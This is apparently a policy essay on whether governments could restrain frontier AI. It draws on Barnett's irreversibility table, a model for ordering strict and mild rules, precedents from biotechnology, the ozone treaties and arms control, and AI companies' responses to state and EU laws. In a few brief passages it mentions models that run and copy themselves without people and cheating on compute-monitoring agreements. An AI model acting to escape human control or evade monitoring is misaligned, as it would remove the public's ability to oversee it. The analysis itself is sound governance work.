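Barnett asks whether governments could still restrain AI if they decided to do so in a few years. He assumes they would use a plan like the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote. Countries would ban training above a compute threshold, move large numbers of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that undermines the threshold, and check that other countries were doing the same. People could keep using existing models. Barnett then lists 15 developments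 that could wreck the plan, sorts them into four groups, and grades how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Subversion of chip monitoring |
| Usefulness of training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer computation by finished models | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research limits | |
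| Dangerous models | Creating one; releasing one; releasing one that can run and copy itself without people | | |
| Political feasibility | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Company influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Hardware is still fairly easy to control because most AI computing power is in a few large data centres and very few factories make the chips. New chips are much easier to track than ones already sold, some of which smugglers have moved without records. Countries that expect a ban might stockpile chips or refuse to let inspectors into military sites. If countries stopped trusting the monitoring equipment, they could still switch the chips off and let rivals check that they were off. Barnett therefore grades this loss of trust as reversible, but switching off the chips would also mean giving up the use of existing models.

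A training threshold works only if dangerous models need large clusters and the models below the threshold are harmless. Better algorithms undermine both conditions. In the extreme case, someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, and a register of data centres would not help. Limits on algorithmic research could slow these improvements, and a secret programme would be harder to staff because few people can advance the frontier. AI that can do the research would remove this staffing constraint.

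Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do catastrophic harm directly, substantially help to build a model that could, or be modified to do either. All three entries for these models are almost impossible to reverse, and they are his main reason for restricting training. The thousands of chips that train a model are hard to hide, but the finished weights are easy to hide. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

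A government that prevents a model from being trained avoids the problems of controlling it afterward. Deleting the model's file would not be enough, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many machines, and nobody has yet found a reliable way to prove to a rival country that every copy is gone. To control the model's use, a government would have to watch even small computing clusters indefinitely. It would also be asking people to give up something valuable that already existed, while they disagreed about how dangerous it was.

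The groups affect one another. As algorithms improve, inspectors have to monitor smaller clusters. This makes inspection more intrusive and gives governments more reason to refuse it.

Barnett rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, which may be too optimistic. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, describes regulation as a race between policymakers, who are learning what the rules should be, and an industry that gains political power as it grows. The industry's power depends on how many voters work in it or supply it, whether those voters live where elections are close, how much the public likes it, and how much money it has. The crypto industry used its wealth to become the largest political contributor in the 2024 American elections. If AI companies do the same, policymakers may be unable to pass the right rule by the time they work out what it is.

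Instead of limiting AI's growth, Callander would prefer to have an agency with some protection from political pressure regulate AI, or to keep the parts of the industry with the most money separate from the parts with the most jobs and public goodwill. The first remedy has since become harder in the United States. As a reader commented under Bullock's article, the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president can remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will.

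Nobody can tell in advance when the losses in Barnett's table will occur, because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or what a model will be able to do until its developer trains it. Barnett therefore wants governments to act early, though he recommends only preparation, not a halt. Scher and colleagues go further and oppose waiting to pause later. They argue that nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear, so the limit should be conservative and should apply before anyone trains a dangerous model.

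But this answer would have been just as good in 2023, when many prominent people signed a letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) judge that letter premature in hindsight. They say that, as of June 2026, more powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and building them had taught people a great deal.

Yet their own model gives early restraint a better justification than the letter did. They assume that a company can scale a technology up but not back down, and that society learns about the dangers partly by scaling and partly by waiting. They also assume that the company gains more than society if things go well or suffers less if they go badly. They prove that a cap on how far the company can scale in each period, raised as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case result whatever the company privately knows. Among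 policies with this guarantee, it is the only one a regulator would never later have reason to replace. The cap is valuable because it lets society stop before reaching a dangerous scale it can't reverse, though going slowly loses some time if the technology proves safe.

This supports a limit that changes with the evidence rather than a permanent ban. The proof does not establish where to set the limit, and it assumes the regulator can enforce one. Koh and Sanguanmoo think society may still be some distance from needing any policy action.

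Early restriction also does political damage if it fails. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argues that advocates who pushed for binding rules after ChatGPT appeared lost credibility and created organised opponents. To justify restrictions on systems that did not yet exist, they had to describe frightening scenarios. Some officials came to see AI-designed pathogens as a more urgent threat than the evidence supported, and later trusted the advocates less. The burdens of such rules are also immediate, while the benefit is a disaster that does not happen. Leicht thinks advocates should have concentrated on government AI safety institutes, which met little resistance and built up expertise.

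Leicht concedes that his argument assumes risks will grow fairly smoothly, with medium-sized accidents along the way that persuade the public. Supporters of early limits can reply that if the first serious accident were also the worst, there would be no better moment to wait for. Nobody can know in advance which will happen, but the cyber risks that alarmed Amodei in 2026 are some evidence for Leicht's assumption, because they changed minds before a catastrophe.

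Another problem is that foreign rivals may carry on if one country stops. Barnett agrees, and says that lasting restraint would need an agreement between the United States and China with intrusive inspections. He cites the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union let each other monitor nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But he thinks world leaders are unlikely to accept such inspections today. Governments may therefore be unable to adopt early the restriction he considers most effective.

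### The case against new restrictions

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues for "permissionless innovation". An article on the institute's *The high price of regulating AI* page summarises this as leaving people free to experiment unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, likewise contrasts speculative fears about AI with tangible and growing benefits.

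The benefits a rule prevents are easy to overlook, because nobody knows which patients would have received a drug that a slower AI industry never found. Winter and Bullock, who want some regulation, describe this loss as well as any opponent does. Restrictions on nuclear power, which regulators probably thought were careful, arguably deprived people of cheap, clean electricity, and hundreds of thousands may have died early from air pollution as a result.

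Opponents also doubt that legislators can write good rules for systems that do not exist. An essay in Lawfare recalls that Elisha Otis's elevators caused panic and then heavy regulation, despite many successful demonstrations. It recommends that any new law be temporary and adds that doing nothing may be best. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) accepts that legislating for new technology is sometimes sensible, but says that "more often, the instinct to legislate outruns its justification". Winter and Bullock give the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which Congress wrote to regulate home taping. The personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once.

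Another risk is regulatory capture, where an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. Ginn, in *Washington Should Let America's AI Flourish*, warns that a complicated federal review would protect incumbents from startups. Callander describes how capture could also narrow the technology. The first companies to succeed lobby for standards that suit their own methods. Newcomers then copy those methods to avoid becoming a political target, and nobody explores the alternatives.

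These arguments are strongest against detailed rules written early. They apply less to a duty to report incidents, and hardly at all to hiring engineers for a government testing body. Winter and Bullock reply that the lesson of nuclear power does not extend to nuclear weapons, which almost nobody would leave to the market. If AI proves to have comparable military importance, governments will eventually intervene. An unprepared government is likely to do so harshly and incompetently, which is the outcome opponents of regulation most want to avoid.

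In *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, Stout (2026) asks where a given risk lies and whether the proposed rule applies there, which is more useful than asking whether AI is risky. The risk of fraud lies with the person committing it, and existing law may be enough. When a model helps to build its own successor, the risk lies with the developer, so Stout's test does not always favour leaving developers alone.

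Cato argues that regulation can't stop people from using AI tools they can download. Barnett accepts nearly the same premise but concludes that governments must act before anyone trains a dangerous model. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that rules before deployment are essential because the risk is irreversible. It also disputes that regulation means falling behind, claiming that early rules on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and biotechnology gave lasting advantages to the countries that followed them. Even if that is true, these precedents may not apply to AI, because the rules mostly restricted weapons, while AI companies sell products that millions of people use at work.

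### How a deadline changes the order

The model with four probabilities treated a strict rule in ten years as equal to one next year. To include a deadline, let *w* be the chance that a restriction adopted later would still work. The chance of ending up with a strict rule that works is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)*sw* if the government tries the strict rule first, and

*w*(*qr* + (1 − *q*)*s*) if it tries the mild rule first.

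As before, *p* and *q* are the chances that the strict and the mild rule pass now, and *r* and *s* are the chances that the strict rule passes later with and without the mild one in place. The deadline affects everything in the second formula but only part of the first, because a strict rule that passes now does not have to wait. With the same invented values as before (*p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.7, *r* = 0.4, *s* = 0.2), the results are:

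| Chance that a later restriction would still work (*w*) | Strict rule first | Mild rule first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 34% |
| 0.8 | 24.4% | 27.2% |
| 0.625 | 21.25% | 21.25% |
| 0.4 | 17.2% | 13.6% |
| 0.2 | 13.6% | 6.8% |

Trying the strict rule at once is better when *w* is below 0.625. If the opportunity had a 20 percent chance of disappearing each year, *w* would be 0.64 after two years and 0.51 after three. A mild-first plan would therefore be slightly better than trying the strict rule at once if it needed two years, but worse if it needed three.

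Much of the dispute is about *w*. Amodei's advice to design policies for today's dangers and respond faster to new ones makes sense if *w* is high. The irreversible losses Barnett describes are reasons to think *w* is falling, and the industry growth Callander describes would reduce *r* and *s* as well. Two people could agree about how every vote in Congress would go and still disagree about which rules should come first, because one thinks a law in 2029 would be as good as a law in 2027 and the other doesn't.

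Estimates of *w* are mostly guesswork, but *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works through one way restrictions could stop working. Two countries agree to freeze their AI capabilities, and each monitors the other. Their stock of computing power still doubles every six months, so a country that cheats can advance faster and faster. At the start of the pause, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up in secret, but after two years it would need only 5.74. The less warning each side has, the more monitoring it must pay for, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

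These numbers come from an illustrative scenario and concern how long a pause could last, not how late it could begin. The effect of monitoring costs is still informative. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, but if it cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain the agreement even at the start.

Political feasibility matters as much as the deadline. If the strict rule had only a 2 percent chance of passing now, it would be better to try the mild rule first unless *w* were below about 0.14. This is the strongest form of Winter and Bullock's point about realism, since even someone who expects the opportunity to disappear soon gains little from trying to pass a law that will almost certainly fail. If failure also strengthened the opposition, as Leicht believes it did, the attempt would be worth even less.

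The calculation also treats *w* as something a government can't change, though Barnett's recommendations are meant to change it. Suppose a later restriction would have a 50 percent chance of working. If the mild measure were an ordinary disclosure law, which wouldn't change that chance, it would be better to start with the strict rule, by 19 percent to 17. If the mild measure were chip tracking, and it raised the chance to 70 percent, starting with it would give 22.6 percent. Raising the chance to just above 57 percent would be enough to make the mild measure the better one to start with.

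None of this would persuade Thierer or Cato, because every restriction that works counts as a success in the model. Someone who expects the restriction to do more harm than good would see a high score as a reason to oppose the first step.

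## What happened when other technologies were restricted?

Nobody can measure those probabilities for AI in advance. But scientists and governments have restricted other technologies, some during research and others only once there were products to sell, and most of these restrictions are old enough for us to judge their effects.

### Recombinant DNA

By 1973 biologists could splice DNA from one species into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might infect the people who worked with it. In July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to pause certain experiments. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) explains that the request covered only experiments that might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability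 to make toxins, and experiments that inserted genes from animal viruses. The committee also asked for safety guidelines and an international meeting, so the pause had a purpose and a likely end.

Many scientists protested, but they all complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The meeting took place seven months later at the Asilomar conference centre in California, where 150 scientists decided that the work should resume under strict rules, though some prominent participants disagreed. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, issued the rules in 1976. Riskier experiments required better-sealed laboratories, and some required bacteria weakened so that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

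Within a few years the dangers appeared minimal, and the rules became looser. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, counts hundreds of millions of experiments since then without a documented hazard to public health. But the early caution led a new European laboratory in Heidelberg to build a high-containment facility that the looser rules soon made obsolete.

The objections came mostly from other scientists. The British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson complained that people who had hardly ever handled pathogens were debating hazards that nobody knew to be real. Some Europeans distrusted the Americans' motives. Charles Weissmann, who directed a molecular biology institute in Zürich, recalled a colleague's theory that the Americans had obtained the first interesting results and would go on exploring them while a moratorium kept everyone else out. The theory was apparently wrong about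 the experiments, but Stanford did file for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause.

The public became involved when Harvard planned a new laboratory. In the summer of 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, banned all recombinant DNA work for three months and set up a board of residents, including clerical workers and physicians, who recommended stricter rules than NIH's. Congress never passed a law, but Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, counts 90 communities around Boston with their own rules by 2024. Biotechnology companies came to find these rules useful because NIH's guidelines did not bind companies without federal grants, so a clear local rule was the best assurance investors could get that angry residents would not shut a plant down. The rules evidently did not drive the industry away, since Greater Boston now has the world's densest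 cluster of biotechnology companies, though Harvard and MIT probably had more to do with that than the rules did.

The guidelines that replaced the seven-month pause have lasted fifty years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a successor that would cover all biohazards and reduce paperwork for low-risk work.

### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, virologists alter a virus in ways that could make it more contagious or more deadly, for example to learn which mutations in bird flu to watch for. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) describes how opposition to this research grew. In July 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and about 20 others called for a proper assessment of its risks and benefits. A group of virologists published a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards,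 and each statement attracted hundreds of signatures. Safety failures that came to light that summer helped the Lipsitch group's case. A government laboratory potentially exposed dozens of its staff to anthrax, someone found forgotten smallpox vials in an NIH storage room, and news emerged that a laboratory had mailed another dangerous virus by mistake.

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. The pause affected 21 projects, 10 of which later received exemptions (Scientific American, *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*). In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a health department review of each risky proposal (NIH, *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, 2017).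 Lipsitch called the review "a small step forward", but thought it should reject such experiments and that limits should also cover privately funded research.

Virologists had the opposite complaint, that the restrictions covered harmless work. One had to pause all his research on ordinary seasonal flu. A team applied for funding in February 2022 to study mutations that already existed in nature. Reviewers rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because the results might no longer be useful after such a long delay.

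After Covid-19, which many experts accept might have started with a laboratory accident, the dispute became partisan. In May 2025, President Trump signed an order that cut off federal funding for gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The policy was due within 120 days, according to Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025), but the government missed the deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The policy appeared in July 2026, more than 14 months after the order.

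The new US policy bans federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, which it defines by seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or helping it evade a vaccine. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) notes that projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended until agencies finish their guidance. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the government does not intend to impede basic research. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) replied that the definitions are broad, the penalties are high, and the policy is likely to leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. Lipsitch, who has wanted tighter rules for over a decade, said in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026) that agencies could apply this policy in ways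 ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". Privately funded research is exempt for now, but CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that officials will look into it.

The review did not make the ban easier to adopt, so the pause, review and ban were not a case of policy sequencing, despite their order. The ban followed a pandemic and a collapse of trust between virologists and the politicians who fund them. After twelve years of practice, it was still unsettled which experiments are dangerous, and limits on AI research would have the same problem.

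### Genetically modified crops in Europe

Once the guidelines were in place, European scientists used recombinant DNA as freely as Americans, and from the 1980s diabetics injected insulin made by modified bacteria with little public opposition. Genetically modified food met more resistance. The first shipments of American modified soya arrived in 1996, months after the British government admitted that beef from cattle with "mad cow disease" had probably infected people. Environmental groups campaigned against the soya, supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own-brand products, and from 1998 the EU stopped approving new modified crops.

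This time seed companies and exporting countries objected to the restriction. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay. By then the EU had already resumed approvals, with strict labelling rules, but this did little to reduce public opposition. In 2015 the EU allowed member states to ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, and more than half did so for all or part of their territory. European farmers still grow only one genetically modified crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. In December 2025, almost thirty years after the first modified soya arrived, EU negotiators agreed to relax the rules for many gene-edited plants.

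Berg finds it paradoxical that countries ban modified food but accept drugs made with the same technique. The difference makes more sense if people judge a product by what they get from it. Insulin made this way keeps diabetics alive, while soya modified to tolerate weedkiller helps farmers but offers shoppers no benefit they can see. Europe imports large amounts of modified soya as animal feed, and shoppers rarely object, perhaps because meat labels don't mention it.

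The limit on research ended quickly, and the public was mostly content to leave the matter to scientists, although Cambridge residents did object to research at a nearby laboratory. The limits on use lasted for decades because the public wanted them. This is weak evidence for a general rule because it covers only one technique on two continents.

### Ozone and nuclear tests

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments responded with a series of international steps.

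| Year | Agreement | What richer countries accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | Joint research and exchange of information, with no cuts |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | A freeze on CFCs, then a cut of half by the end of the 1990s |
| 1990 | London revision | An end to CFCs by 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen revision | An end to CFCs by 1996 |
| 2016 | Kigali amendment | Cuts in hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced CFCs but warm the climate |

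The first agreement was little more than a transparency measure, and a ban followed within a few years. The prospect of substitutes explains much of that change. The American company DuPont, the largest producer, opposed controls for years, then supported international limits in 1986 and announced in 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, and it expected to sell the replacements. The treaty's design also helped. Governments could tighten the cuts for chemicals already on the list without ratifying a new agreement, and poorer countries had ten extra years and, from 1990, a fund to help them switch. The evidence of damage also grew at the right time, as British researchers reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. The early steps alone therefore don't explain the later ones, although the prospect of limits gave companies a reason to look for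 substitutes.

Limits on nuclear testing began with a much stronger first step and then stalled. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They said in the treaty's preamble that they wanted to end all tests for all time. But they could still test underground, and American military chiefs supported the treaty on condition that such tests continue vigorously. The United States conducted roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

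A comprehensive ban on nuclear tests opened for signature only in 1996, and it cannot enter into force until 44 named countries ratify it. The US Senate voted it down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. India refused to sign and conducted its own tests in 1998. It argued that the ban would preserve the advantage of countries that had already done all the testing they needed, the same complaint Weissmann's colleague had made about the Americans and DNA.

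The 1963 treaty dealt with the radioactive fallout that voters had noticed in their children's milk, but it let the weapons programmes continue. Public pressure for a complete ban faded as the fallout declined. This resembles crowding out, but the treaty was still worth having because it prevented much radioactive pollution. The unratified ban has also had some effect. In the 25 years after the Senate vote, only North Korea is known to have exploded a nuclear device.

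An AI law could fail in the same way if it stopped the public mishaps that worry voters but did not affect training or internal use. The Montreal Protocol avoided this problem because even its weak early targets applied to the production and use of CFCs, the activities governments eventually had to end.

### Weapons without substitutes

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) give a more pessimistic reading of arms control in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*. They reviewed arms control treaties since the mid-nineteenth century and found no clear case in which major powers gave up developing a powerful military technology without having a ready substitute, though they discuss three apparent exceptions.

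- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned developing and stockpiling germ weapons. Nuclear weapons were a better deterrent, and germs could infect the side that used them. The treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union flagrantly violated it.
- The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned placing nuclear weapons in orbit. The superpowers had largely lost interest in doing so, and the treaty limited deployment, not development.
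- The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences that did not work well. The United States withdrew when they began to look viable.

The test bans fit the claim fairly well. Underground tests could replace atmospheric ones, and by 1996 the established nuclear powers had proven designs and were turning to computer simulation. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is harder to reconcile with the claim, because the leading naval powers limited their battleships, then the main measure of strength at sea. But the treaty capped the number and size of ships rather than research, the signatories put more money into cruisers, and it lapsed at the end of 1936.

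One weakness of the claim is that "powerful" and "ready substitute" are easy to define after the fact, since a weapon that nobody develops will always look less useful than one that everybody has. The Soviet Union would hardly have run a huge secret germ weapons programme if it had considered the weapons worthless, so at least one major power agreed to give up something it valued. But it then cheated, which supports the worry behind the claim, that a major power will keep such a promise only if others can check. Whether anyone could check compliance with an AI agreement is a separate question from whether there is a precedent for one.

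If the pattern holds for AI, governments will accept limits on fielding military AI, or on how much of it they have, sooner than limits on developing it. Emery-Xu and colleagues see AI as easier to regulate than nuclear weapons in one respect, because companies do most of the leading work. A court can fine a company that breaks the rules, while states often break treaties without much consequence. This advantage would shrink if governments took over the most advanced projects.

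### How AI differs

The scientists who paused in 1974 gave up some months of research on a technique that had not yet produced anything to sell. Berg doubts that the Asilomar approach would work where economic interests are strong. Frontier developers have far more at stake in their models than DuPont had in CFCs, because the models are their main business or central to their plans. A 2017 AI conference, also held at Asilomar, produced a list of principles but no concrete measures to contain risk.

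Governments also had an easier way to stop the biologists than they would have with AI developers. Undark cites an estimate that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do the riskiest gain-of-function work. In the United States, NIH has historically funded that research, so it could pause the work by withholding grants. Frontier AI developers are also few, so a limit on training would be easier to supervise than a limit on use by millions of customers. But these companies spend private money, so a government would need a law or their consent to impose a limit.

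AI also develops faster. NIH issued its guidelines two years after Berg's letter, and richer countries stopped producing most CFCs 22 years after the first warning. By the estimates Barnett cites, a training compute threshold would be badly out of date after two years. A rule that officials can adjust without a new treaty or statute, as they could with the CFC cuts, would suit AI better.

In both fields, some of the people closest to the work proposed limits on it. Berg thinks the public trusted the scientists because they did this when they plainly had reason to want to be left alone. He had also paused his own most worrying experiment before asking others to stop. Amodei has asked for limits that would bind Anthropic, but Anthropic continues to train models while he argues for them, and its competitors have better grounds for suspicion than the Europeans did in 1974. Emery-Xu and colleagues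 write that a company unsure of winning a race has reason to want limits on it, while one that expects to win may prefer weaker limits or rules that mainly keep others out. Developers may therefore be most willing to accept a shared limit while none is clearly ahead.

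## What have AI companies and researchers opposed, and what have they accepted?

AI companies' reactions to the laws that American states and the EU have debated or adopted since 2024 only partly fit the expectation that companies would oppose limits on development more strongly than limits on deployment. That expectation seems natural because a company that cannot train a model loses everything the model might have earned, while a ban on one use closes only one market.

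### California's two bills

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill covered AI systems that cost more than $100 million to develop, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California's AI Safety Bill*. Some duties applied before training began. One, quoted in Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*, was that a developer must be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown". Developers also had to write a safety protocol, test each model before release, hire an outside auditor every year, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. If a violation caused serious harm, the state could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computation used to train the model.

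None of this limited how capable a model could be. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI blog thezvi, thought SB 1047 mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. The bill therefore acted early but restricted training very little.

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill anyway. In a letter to Wiener, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should handle risks such as biological weapons, since states would compete with it for scarce experts. It also warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. According to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024), Wiener replied that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". He was nearly right, since OpenAI objected to a state board and the state attorney general enforcing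 the bill but never claimed that the tests or the shutdown requirement were too hard. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts.

Other critics worried about models with downloadable weights, because the original developer might be liable for what other people did with them. Many startups build on such models, so the bill was also opposed by companies that would never spend $100 million on training. After winning amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting the bill, including some whose employers opposed it.

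Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) objected to basing the rule on a model's size and cost, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and the public might feel safer than it was. He also complained that the bill applied regardless of whether a model was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions. He did not object to state regulation itself, and mentioned signing more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. OpenAI had similarly invited states in its letter to write rules on deepfakes and bias in hiring.

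Exactly one year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, tell the state about serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. It has no compulsory audits or shutdown requirements, and does not oblige a company to hold back a dangerous model. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, the first penalty could have reached $10 million for a model whose training computation cost $100 million, and more for a more expensive model.

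Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European rules, and welcomed the law after he signed it. Some trade groups still opposed it. The law has applied since January 2026.

Several differences could explain why SB 53 became law after Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The bills have different penalties, audit requirements and liability rules. Newsom also had good reason to sign SB 53, because it largely followed a report from experts he had asked for advice after the veto. The two outcomes therefore don't establish that companies accept rules on finished models and reject rules on training, especially since SB 53 also covers internal use.

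### New York removes a limit on release

New York's RAISE Act is a slightly better test because legislators changed it after both houses passed it. The June 2025 version prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. They kept the duty to report incidents within 72 hours and assigned oversight to a new office in the state's financial regulator. The law takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final version while asking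 for a federal law.

New York therefore dropped the limit on deployment and kept the duty to disclose. The lower fines may have mattered more to companies than the removal of the ban, since few developers expect to release a model that a court would call unreasonably dangerous.

### Election money

Even the weaker version faced well-funded opposition. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. It chose Alex Bores, a state assemblymember who helped write that version, as an early target. The network wants light regulation and one set of national rules in place of state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) described the aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

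A company's public position on a law does not always show what its leaders will fund. Leading the Future began in August 2025 with about $100 million. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were also among the biggest donors. So OpenAI spoke in favour of the RAISE Act while its president helped pay for a campaign against the man who co-wrote it.

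The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race for Congress. Stan gives a slightly higher total for that race, with more than $8.1 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result is hard to read as a vote against AI rules. The loss may still discourage legislators from sponsoring AI bills.

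The networks became more cautious after the primaries. A week before the November election, only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by Sledge's count. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the losing Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Across the cycle, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, and Leading the Future finished with just over $20 million left.

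*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Democrats won control of Congress and that the pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. A national swing partly explains this, since most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, including those Public First supported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The crypto industry's 2024 spending, which Leading the Future copied, had frightened legislators much more. But AI companies still have the money to try again, and lobbying a legislature costs less and attracts less attention than winning a Senate seat.

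### Limits on use in Colorado and Europe

Colorado's AI Act of May 2024 was close to what Newsom and OpenAI recommended to California a few months later. The law applied to AI of any size that helps decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment, and it required reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Many businesses that used such systems had to assess them every year, tell people about them and let people appeal unfavorable decisions.

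Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it was due to take effect in February 2026. Startups, employers, banks and hospitals complained about the cost and the vague definitions, while consumer groups defended the law. Negotiations over a replacement failed in August 2025, partly because software developers and the businesses that buy from them each wanted the other to bear the liability. Legislators moved the start date to June 2026. The frontier developer xAI sued in April 2026 to stop the law. In May, Colorado replaced it with a narrower law that relies mostly on notices, explanations and human review. The new law takes effect in January 2027.

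This counts as backlash because opposition grew after adoption, drew in businesses that had paid little attention to the original bill, and weakened the law before anyone had to comply with it.

The EU's AI Act allows a cleaner comparison because it regulates both models and uses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. They must notify the European Commission when they know that a model will cross the Act's compute threshold, which can be before training ends. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Meta must still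 comply with the law, and the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or marks exams, were due to apply in August 2026. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to delay the rules for both models and high-risk uses by two years. The EU started the model rules on time but postponed the main rules on high-risk uses to December 2027, and those for AI inside products such as medical devices to August 2028. Civil society groups objected that people would go without protection in the meantime.

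The Commission's best argument for the delay was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards explaining how companies could comply. This was more than an excuse. The standards were late because they had to suit thousands of organisations using software for hiring, exams and border control, while the code of practice had to satisfy perhaps a dozen developers, most of which already had safety policies.

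### Chip controls divide the industry

Export controls on AI chips apply at an earlier stage than any of these laws. The United States introduced the main controls on sales to China in October 2022. Nvidia has consistently opposed them, arguing that they hand the Chinese market to local rivals. It wrote off about $4.5 billion in early 2025 when the government restricted the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with the earlier rules.

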